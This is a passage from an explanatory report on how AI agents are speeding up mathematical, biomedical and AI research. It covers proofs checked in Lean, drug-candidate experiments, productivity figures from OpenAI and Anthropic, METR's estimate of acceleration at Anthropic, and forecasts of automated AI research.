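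Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue a research direction it learned about from the pair, and whether their private Codex material had played a role. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before publication. In its announcement, it conceded that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products might have helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that OpenAI said an investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts.

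The dispute affects how much of the discovery to attribute to the agents, but not whether the theorem is true. The agents didn't need a tip to consider an outside force, because the official problem allows one and OpenAI gave them every version. But the rumour prompted people to make the attempt, and people also decided when to concentrate the agents on this problem.

### What the computer checked

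Even when the formal statement in Lean matches the intended claim, people who want to rely on the written paper's argument have to check that argument separately.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, use a simple example to show that a written proof can be wrong even when Lean accepts a proof of the same theorem. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model produced a Lean proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. The theorem was true, but the written proof was still wrong.

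Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. For another estimate, the paper and the Lean code prove different bounds by different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong. But mathematicians who want to reuse the paper's intermediate steps can't assume that Lean has checked them.

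People can also simplify the argument. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026), by mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai, still runs to more than 100 pages. Mathematicians understand less of Alpöge's November proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a family of functions linked to prime numbers. An internal AI model generated the proof as a huge Lean file without a conventional paper, and Tao expects mathematicians to need some time to work out its strategy.

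### The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had made about quantum computers. They had asked whether a quantum computer can answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer needs. The theorem implies that for most inputs it can't.

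The proof is about polynomials. If a quantum computer reads a string of 0s and 1s T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in those bits. The polynomial's degree, d, is at most 2T, and its value stays between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example:

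f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x₃ is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2 when x₂ is 1 and has no effect otherwise, so its influence is half of 0.04, or 0.02. The influence of x₂ is also 0.02, for the same reason.

Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that every such polynomial has at least one fairly influential bit, unless its value hardly varies. The new proof shows that, for a fixed amount of variation, some bit in a polynomial of degree d has an influence of at least about 1/d⁶. For degree 10, that is roughly one millionth, regardless of how many bits the input has. An ordinary computer can therefore find an influential bit, read it, and repeat until the remaining polynomial is almost constant. The number of reads it needs grows only as a fixed power of T.

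Swayne (2026) notes in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the theorem concerns how many times an algorithm reads the data, not its total computing time. The theorem also does not affect quantum advantages that depend on a pattern in the input, such as that of the best-known quantum method for factoring large numbers.

The company's research system ran several copies of a non-public Anthropic model and had a complete proof on the third day, which Lean accepted. People then gave the system related problems, and while working on them it improved the result twice. The proof draws on earlier work by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August have studied the new proof and written an explanation for experts.

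The company's announcement doesn't describe how the copies of the model shared the work. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says he doesn't know what the research system contributed beyond the model. He was surprised that the conjecture was missing from a large set of results OpenAI released in October, since he assumed OpenAI had tried to prove it. If OpenAI did try, Physical Superintelligence may have succeeded because of its research system, Anthropic's model or luck.

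### Co-Scientist's drug candidates

Gottweis and colleagues tested whether Google's Co-Scientist could identify drugs developed for other purposes that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Experts chose five of the system's suggestions, and a laboratory tested them on leukaemia cells in a dish. Three reduced the cells' survival. For binimetinib, a melanoma drug, the concentration that halved cell survival (the IC50) was as low as 7 nanomolar, which is a strong effect at a small dose.

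Earlier laboratory work had linked some of these drugs to leukaemia, so the team also asked for candidates without such evidence. One of the three it tested, KIRA6, had an IC50 as low as 13 nanomolar. KIRA6 may have been new as a treatment for leukaemia, but it blocks a protein called IRE1α, and other researchers had reported in 2016 that blocking this protein could kill leukaemia cells.

Gary Peltz's group at Stanford University used Co-Scientist to look for treatments for liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. The system proposed three kinds of drug that change how cells switch genes on and off. The group tested these, along with two drugs Peltz had chosen, on small liver-like structures grown from human cells. Two of the system's three reduced scarring, and neither of Peltz's did. Five drugs are too few to show that the system chooses better than an expert. Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology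 company Alcyomics told *New Scientist* that the system's drugs were already well known to reduce scarring.

In a third case, José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had already found experimentally that certain pieces of parasitic DNA spread between bacterial species by taking tails from different viruses. Before the group published this result, Penadés asked Co-Scientist how the DNA spread between species, and after two days it ranked the same explanation first. The system had access to a 2023 paper in which the group described the DNA using virus tails to spread, so much of the answer was already available. Penadés said that the published pieces were scattered and the system had put them together. The case is therefore a rediscovery test with a strong hint, and it is weaker evidence of discovery than the drug experiments.

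### Robin and Kosmos

FutureHouse, a nonprofit research organisation, asked its system Robin to find a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature and proposed helping a layer of cells behind the retina clear away debris. It also proposed an experiment and a list of drugs to try. People carried out the laboratory work, and Robin analysed the data and suggested what to test next.

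In the first round, a drug that blocks an enzyme called ROCK made cultured cells take up more material. Robin then suggested related drugs, and the best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. In another experiment Robin proposed, cells treated with a ROCK inhibitor showed higher activity of ABCA1, a gene that helps cells remove fats. Ghareeb and colleagues, who built Robin, report that the work took about two and a half months from the initial idea to the paper.

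They also say that nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for this disease. This novelty is narrow, because researchers had already studied ROCK inhibitors in other eye diseases and used them to grow the same type of retinal cell. The experiment measured how cells behave in a dish and did not test whether the drug protects patients' sight.

Kosmos, from FutureHouse's commercial spin-off Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a question from a user and spends up to 12 hours reading papers and analysing the data. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener and colleagues (2025) asked experts to check 102 statements from its reports. The experts judged 79.4% of the statements accurate overall. They judged 85.5% of those based on data analysis accurate, but only 57.9% of those that combined evidence into an interpretation, which is the kind of statement a discovery usually depends on.

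The team highlighted seven findings. Three matched results that human researchers had already obtained but Kosmos had not read, and the team considered the other four new. In one of those four, Kosmos used genetic data to argue that higher blood levels of the enzyme SOD2 may reduce scarring of the heart. Studies in mice had already suggested that SOD2 protects the heart, and a statistical analysis of human genes is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes the enzyme's level. Kosmos based most of its findings on existing measurements, so its success reveals little about how well it would choose new experiments.

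### The Virtual Lab's nanobodies

For the Virtual Lab's project on new COVID-19 variants, the agents chose nanobodies over antibodies because nanobodies are smaller and easier to design on a computer. The agents selected existing protein-design programs, wrote the code to connect them, and used this pipeline to modify known nanobodies.

The pipeline produced 92 designs, which John Pak's laboratory made and tested. Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built 'scientists' get the job* reports that two of them bound to the spike protein of recent variants. The virus uses this protein to enter cells. Binding is only a first step, since a nanobody can attach to a virus without stopping infection.

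According to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* (2026), the agents' central planning took one or two hours and the whole design process took a few days. Pak said the agents had no information about his laboratory's equipment or its scientists' interests, so the scientists had to choose among the recommendations. Kyle Swanson, who led the project with James Zou, said the agents sometimes suggested impractical experiments and "were too agreeable with each other".

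Zou's group has since built the Virtual Biotech, a larger system with thousands of agents. It proposed a lung cancer treatment that attaches a drug to an antibody against the protein B7-H3. The Stanford Daily reports that Merck independently made the same discovery months later. But in 2023 Merck had agreed to co-develop a drug of this type that was already in clinical trials. This suggests that the proposal was sensible, but not that it was ahead of the field.

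### The cost of checking a candidate

Mathematical agents can afford to fail far more often than laboratory agents can. Zitnik makes this contrast in general terms, and a small calculation shows how large the effect can be. If g is the cost of generating a candidate and c the cost of checking it, a budget B pays for

N = B / (g + c)

candidates. If each has an independent chance p of being right, the chance of finding at least one right answer is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

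Suppose the budget is $110,000, each candidate costs $10 to generate and one in 1,000 is right. These are illustrative prices, not measured ones.

| | Proof checker | Laboratory assay |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one check | $1 | $1,000 |
| Candidates the budget allows | 10,000 | 109 |
| Expected number of right answers | 10 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one right answer | Over 99.9% | 10% |

The assay can also produce false positives. At a 5% false-positive rate, about five of every 100 useless candidates would pass, and the laboratory would have to pay for more tests to rule them out. When a wrong proof fails in Lean, it can be discarded at almost no further expense.

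Choosing better candidates can make up for expensive checks. If one in 20 of the agents' candidates were right, 109 assays would find at least one success more than 99% of the time. Research judgment therefore matters more in the laboratory than in mathematics. Human choices also matter more there, since the experts who picked five leukaemia drugs from a longer list may have removed many bad ones.

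OpenAI's October release shows how research changes when results are easy to check. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that an internal model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced 722 manuscripts. Even if each manuscript solved a different problem, more than four fifths of the attempts led to nothing that OpenAI released. But about half of the manuscripts were still unverified when OpenAI released them, and within days it had withdrawn three because of a sign error and revised 14.

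Even when a proof is easy to check, generating it can be expensive. The programmer Simon Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens used in OpenAI's September effort would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At the same rate, the 130 billion tokens used for Navier–Stokes would have cost $6.5 million. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside guess that OpenAI's own computing cost was near $1 million. At either price, few organisations could afford many such attempts.

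### A community or one strong model

A third mathematical result from AI came in August 2026, when Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had made progress on the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. Claude proved that more than 66% of them do, up from the roughly 42% proved previously. A staff member without mathematical training had asked it to work on the problem. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, it considered more than 600 ideas and coordinated about 60 subagents. Mathematicians condensed the argument before it was formalised in Lean, and an independent proof later reached the same figure by another method.

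| Result | Agents | Time to a proof | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros of the Riemann zeta function | About 60 subagents | Not reported | 31 million |
| Euler equations, no outside force | Nearly 100 | About 50 hours | Not reported |
| Navier–Stokes equations, smooth force | About 10,000 | 88 hours | 130 billion |
| Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture | Not reported | Third day of the run | Not reported |

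The Navier–Stokes agents used about 4,000 times as many tokens as Claude did on the zeta function. The comparison shows that a major result doesn't always need thousands of agents, but the problems and models differ too much to conclude that a small team is more efficient.

None of the companies has reported running the same model on the same problem with the same number of tokens but without messages between the agents, an experiment that would settle whether the messages help. When a program can check whether a proof is correct, even isolated agents can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. Sharing helps most when no single attempt is likely to solve the whole problem, because one agent can then start from another's partial result.

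OpenAI's run offers some evidence of this benefit. Agents working on Navier–Stokes started with the Euler solution that another group had found, and the successful group later received findings from the others. But OpenAI's staff arranged both transfers, and the model also improved during the run. The run is therefore better evidence for sharing intermediate results under human direction than for a community that sets its own agenda. OpenAI does not mention any of the grants, reputations or agent-run journals that designers of agent societies propose.

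The laboratory cases provide even less evidence about communities. Co-Scientist, Robin and the Virtual Lab are each a fixed team working towards a goal that people set, and none of their developers tested an equal number of proposals from a single model in the same assay. Such a comparison would be fairly easy for the nanobodies. One agent would produce 92 designs, and the laboratory would test them mixed with the team's 92, without knowing which were which. But with a success rate near 2%, 92 designs of each kind could reveal only a very large difference.

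## Measurements of how far agents have speeded up research

A company that announces a theorem or a drug candidate has chosen to report a success. Routine statistics also cover failures and ordinary days, so they could show whether agents have changed the pace of research as a whole. AI companies now publish some figures on their own research, and the evaluator METR has collected public records of discoveries in several fields. Most of the companies' figures count how much work agents do, which is much easier to measure than what anyone learned from it.

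### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The definition doesn't specify a success rate, so outsiders can't check whether the system meets it. OpenAI next aims to build a full automated researcher by March 2028.

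By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Until June, they had run for less time in total than the human staff worked. The figure measures running time, so a faster agent that finished the same work sooner would lower it. Since 3.1 workdays is about 25 hours, a researcher could nearly match the average by leaving one agent running day and night. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) interprets the figure as a measure of output, with agents producing more than three days of research for each human day.

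The median researcher used more than $600 of model input and output a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. These amounts measure how much text the models processed, including text from failed attempts. OpenAI also counted more experiments per experimenter in August than at any time since it began tracking them in January 2025. However, its computing supply had also grown greatly, so the increase can't be credited to agents alone.

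OpenAI then sorted the agents' tokens by type of work. Code made up the largest share in January. By August every type had grown, especially technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. Token counts understate the importance of planning, because a decision to drop a project may take one sentence, while the project's code may take thousands of lines. OpenAI's own statement that people set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue is better evidence that they still direct the work.

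OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded at their tasks, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had intervened at least once. That figure counts both small corrections and rescues.

OpenAI concedes that overall progress "likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics". As agents take over some tasks, the tasks they can't do take up more of the researchers' time and delay the rest of the work. Computing power can also run short.

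### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its main codebase. It also reports that the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

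In March, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, since METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) also criticized an earlier staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports. It thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, and objected to the sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

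In May, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks, those where the engineer couldn't specify the problem clearly. This was up 50 percentage points in six months, according to another Claude model that judged the sessions. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. The task was hard, but it was easy to check whether the crashes had stopped.

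Anthropic also tried to measure research judgment. It found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A judge that knew how each session had ended preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Opus 4.5 was the best model in November 2025. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

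The comparison favours the models because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Nobody carried out the suggestions, so the judge had to guess where they would have led. This makes the test more useful for comparing models with each other than with people.

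### How output can double while progress hardly changes

Suppose ten researchers run 100 experiments a quarter, and ten of the experiments lead to lasting improvements in a model. The researchers have more ideas than they can test, so they start with the most promising. Agents then let them run 200 experiments. The second hundred test less promising ideas, and only one of them works. Each researcher now runs 20 experiments a quarter instead of 10 and probably writes about twice as much code, but the number of improvements has risen only from 10 to 11.

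If the researchers couldn't tell good ideas from bad ones in advance, the second hundred experiments would succeed as often as the first, and the number of improvements would double too. The company would report the same rise in experiments either way.

Thomas Kwa of METR has examined what Anthropic's eightfold rise in code implies for the speed of its research. A commenter on his analysis argued that if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise would therefore mean that researchers now write code they wouldn't have bothered with before, or that the kind of work has changed. Anthropic says this extra work includes exploratory tools and long-postponed repairs. It also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck.

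Researchers disagree widely about how much gains in staff productivity speed up overall progress. Anthropic estimated that the gain would have to be roughly ten times larger than the one it had observed to double progress, which puts the threshold near fortyfold if the observed gain was fourfold. Redwood Research rejects this estimate in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that progress would double if people worked about five times faster. By that guess, a true fourfold gain would already bring Anthropic close to doubling its pace.

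### An outside estimate of Anthropic's pace

To measure the results directly, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

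The estimate is based mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration in AI progress. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace had doubled from 1 to 2, for example, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase. The pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast.

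The 80% figure is much less certain than the acceleration, because benchmark progress can speed up for reasons other than agents. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. At the time, Anthropic's best model could complete only software tasks that take people about four minutes, so agents can hardly have caused that speedup.

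Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The evidence METR saw often had several plausible readings. Anthropic had also been more cautious in public than in private. The public version of an August document said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version called a doubling plausible, and that METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from one of the indicators in it.

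### Discoveries in the public record

If agents are speeding up research generally, discoveries should be arriving faster outside AI companies too. In August 2026 METR published *How much has discovery accelerated?*, which looks for changes in the rate of discovery since January. Agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

The clearest rise is in software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit:

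| Software | Found in 2025 | Found in 2026, up to the date shown | Annual rate compared with 2025 | Share credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

The number of flaws found has risen faster than the number of serious ones. In cURL, a program for transferring data, 12 of the 15 flaws credited to AI were low-severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. Across all software, the number of disclosed vulnerabilities rose 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, but the number known to have been exploited rose only 10%. Attackers can take months or years to exploit a flaw, so the number exploited may later show a similar rise.

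In mathematics, METR found a likely but less certain acceleration. The number of new combinatorics preprints nearly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, but a preprint isn't necessarily a discovery. AI had also helped to solve two problems and part of a third from well-known lists of open questions. METR called this weak evidence, because so few problems on these lists are solved each year. METR's data stop in early August, when six of the seven Millennium problems were still open, and the acceleration has become much clearer since then. OpenAI's agents settled one of the six, Navier–Stokes, in September, and Tao reports that in November an AI model proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers another.

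METR found no clear acceleration in optimisation, the search for faster or more efficient programs. It examined seven series, including the NanoGPT speedrun, to which AI had made five credited contributions. Some of the series are updated too rarely to show a recent change clearly. The record for one data-compression prize hasn't changed since 2023, and the makers of Gurobi, a commercial program for planning problems, publish only one speed comparison a year. The chess program Stockfish provides better data, because every new version plays 20,000 games against the same opponent. It has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of a recent jump.

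### Why some fields have speeded up more than others

METR offers four possible explanations but doesn't choose between them. The simplest is increased spending. Anthropic alone has promised up to $100 million of model credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and fear of AI-assisted attacks may also have led people to search harder by ordinary means. That would help explain why Microsoft's total rose so much when the company credited AI with so few of the flaws. However, some finders may have used AI without mentioning it.

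The fields may also differ in how well they suit language models. A likely reason is that some have more of Cunningham and Shetty's low apples left. Old software contains many flaws that nobody has looked for, while programmers have been improving Stockfish for years. Ease of checking can't explain the whole difference, because a program can time a speedrun as easily as it can test many software flaws.

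A third possibility is that companies keep their discoveries secret. Google DeepMind has reported that its agent AlphaEvolve made one part of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. Companies may have made many such improvements without announcing them, which could hide an acceleration in AI training methods. But secrecy can't explain Stockfish's steady rate, because anyone can test each new version.

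Finally, poor data can hide a change. METR had to use the years of the papers cited to guess when mathematicians solved many of Paul Erdős's problems, and the reconstructed rate also rose in 2024 for reasons METR couldn't explain. But Stockfish's record is unusually precise, so its steady rate of improvement is more likely to reflect low spending on agents, a lack of easy improvements, or both.

### What evidence would help

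The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wants evidence that would let governments and the public follow the automation of AI research. AISI's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, explains that faster progress could leave too little time to measure new capabilities, assess their risks and test safeguards. Evidence about speed alone would not show whether there was too little time for this work. AISI is also uncertain how far and how fast automation will go, and sees reasons why progress could slow down.

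*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures and recommends using them together because each has weaknesses. For example, records of how researchers spend their time could show whether the hours saved on coding now go into reviewing agents' work. How companies divide spending between staff and computing could show whether agents are replacing people. Chan and colleagues also want companies to compare progress in safety research with progress in capabilities, and to record how often agents' mistakes escape human review. Companies could give the most sensitive figures to governments in confidence.

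Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measures: how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These would make companies easier to compare, but the first measures how much work agents do, not how much they speed up research.

Randomised trials, which Chan and colleagues also propose, would give firmer evidence of the agents' effect. A company could randomly assign similar projects to teams with and without agents, then compare the results. Such trials take much more effort than a survey, and the accounts OpenAI and Anthropic have published of their own research don't include a randomised trial.

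## Forecasts of automated research and their uncertainty

Published forecasts of when AI will be able to take over research, or expert work in general, now range from 2027 to 2050. In November 2026, several forecasters moved their dates earlier because METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

### The current forecasts

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts two milestones. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" (SAR) exists when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers working without AI. A "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work.

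Clark's *Automating AI Research* (May 2026) estimates when AI R&D could happen with no human involvement, meaning that an AI system could plausibly build its own successor. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, but says he relied mainly on public information.

The forecasting group Sentinel also changed its mind, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *"I was seriously wrong"* (2026). In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute polled AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events), and it published their answers in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

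| Forecaster | Milestone | Date or probability | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A full automated AI researcher | By March 2028 | Company target |
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Trends, a model of research speed-up and judgment |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | The same |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 (previously 2031) | Forecasters' judgment |
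| Clark | AI R&D with no human involvement | At least 60% by the end of 2028 | Judgment from public benchmarks and papers |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it comes this century | Poll |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median of 2047, if it comes this century | Poll |

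### How much the milestones explain

The forecasts for AI research alone are close together, and most of the gap between them could come from their different milestones. Clark's milestone is a system that can build its successor, even if it works slowly and has few new ideas, while a SAR must be worth more to a company than the best human team in the world. A single forecaster could therefore expect Clark's milestone a year or more before a SAR.

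The AI Futures Project expects its milestone, TED-AI, about 20 years earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's panels expect theirs, even though TED-AI is harder in one respect. It has to beat top experts, while the panels' milestone requires only that AI beat 90th-percentile professionals, so the difference between the milestones can't explain the gap.

Some of the gap may come from the word "every" in the panels' question. If 100 occupations each had an independent 99% chance of meeting the standard by some date, the chance that all 100 would meet it is only 37%. But progress in different occupations is not independent, and "virtually all tasks" is nearly as demanding as "every". The panels also answered before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and METR's report on Anthropic. The rest of the gap is probably real disagreement, mainly about how soon an automated AI researcher would produce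 systems that excel at everything else.

Forecasters disagree less when they are predicting the same milestone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 a little under 50%, while the AI Futures Project thinks it likely. Mowshowitz also warns that people use "timelines" for quite different events. One person could give different dates for the arrival of a capability, its effect on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

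### Extending the trend in task length

A common way to forecast automation is to measure the length of the tasks that AI can complete and extend the trend. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure that METR uses in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and had models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. Clark lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024 and 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025.

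If the horizon doubles every d months, the time it takes to grow from H₀ to H is

t = d × log₂(H/H₀)

For the time horizon H₀, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. For the doubling time d, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports four months.

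H depends on the milestone. One that the AI Futures Project uses is the "Automated Coder", which exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group cut the horizon it thinks this needs from three years to one. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so

t = 4 × log₂(2,000/12) ≈ 29.5 months

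That gives July 2028, counting from February 2026. Newer models should have longer horizons, but at this rate the best horizon in December 2026 would be about 68 hours, and starting the calculation there would still give July 2028.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Doublings needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | July 2028 |
| Starting horizon of 66 hours, the top of METR's 95% confidence interval | 4.9 | September 2027 |
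| Starting horizon of 5.3 hours, the bottom of the interval | 8.6 | December 2028 |
| Required horizon of one working month (167 hours) | 3.8 | May 2027 |
| Required horizon of three working years | 9.0 | January 2029 |
| Doubling time of 210 days | 7.4 | May 2030 |

The doubling time affects the forecast date most. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Together, the least favourable inputs in the table give a date of December 2031, and the most favourable give July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic still relied on people to direct and review their agents' work in July 2026, so at least one of the favourable inputs must be wrong.

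Errors in the human completion times matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in those times, including failed human attempts, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at a four-month doubling time that shifts the predicted date by only about five months. The true doubling time could be different if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

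A straight-line trend also assumes that each doubling is equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in 2023 and 2024 may reflect this easier range. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty was close to a straight line, so the problem affects recent growth less. However, few of METR's tasks are long enough to show whether this holds for longer tasks.

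The required horizon is even harder to justify. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

### Modelling the speed-up of research

For this reason, Lifland and colleagues now prefer to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they subtract 1 and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles. Rises from 1.5 to 2 and from 2 to 3 each count as one doubling. They extend this trend until uplift reaches the level they expect from an Automated Coder. However, most uplift figures come from asking staff, who may overestimate.

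A randomised trial could measure uplift more reliably. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning program run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The trial compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much either helps over using no AI. It also covers only one task, which has a clear score.

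For their November update, Lifland and colleagues began with METR's figures for Anthropic, which they take to mean that AI is making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. They then estimated when a SAR would arrive in several ways:

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
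| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assuming that software improvements alone can keep accelerating progress | Sometime in 2027 |
| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

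These methods agree quite well, but they are not independent. Several use data from Anthropic, and METR's report is the largest single influence on the overall forecast. If METR has overestimated AI's contribution, several of the dates are too early.

Another problem with the February 2027 date is that it relies on the most extreme runs of a model that had just made a poor prediction. The date comes from keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up by November, which had less than a 4% chance in even the group's most aggressive August forecast. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the date moved later. They looked for the cause of the model's error but reached no firm conclusion.

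### Polling experts and setting targets

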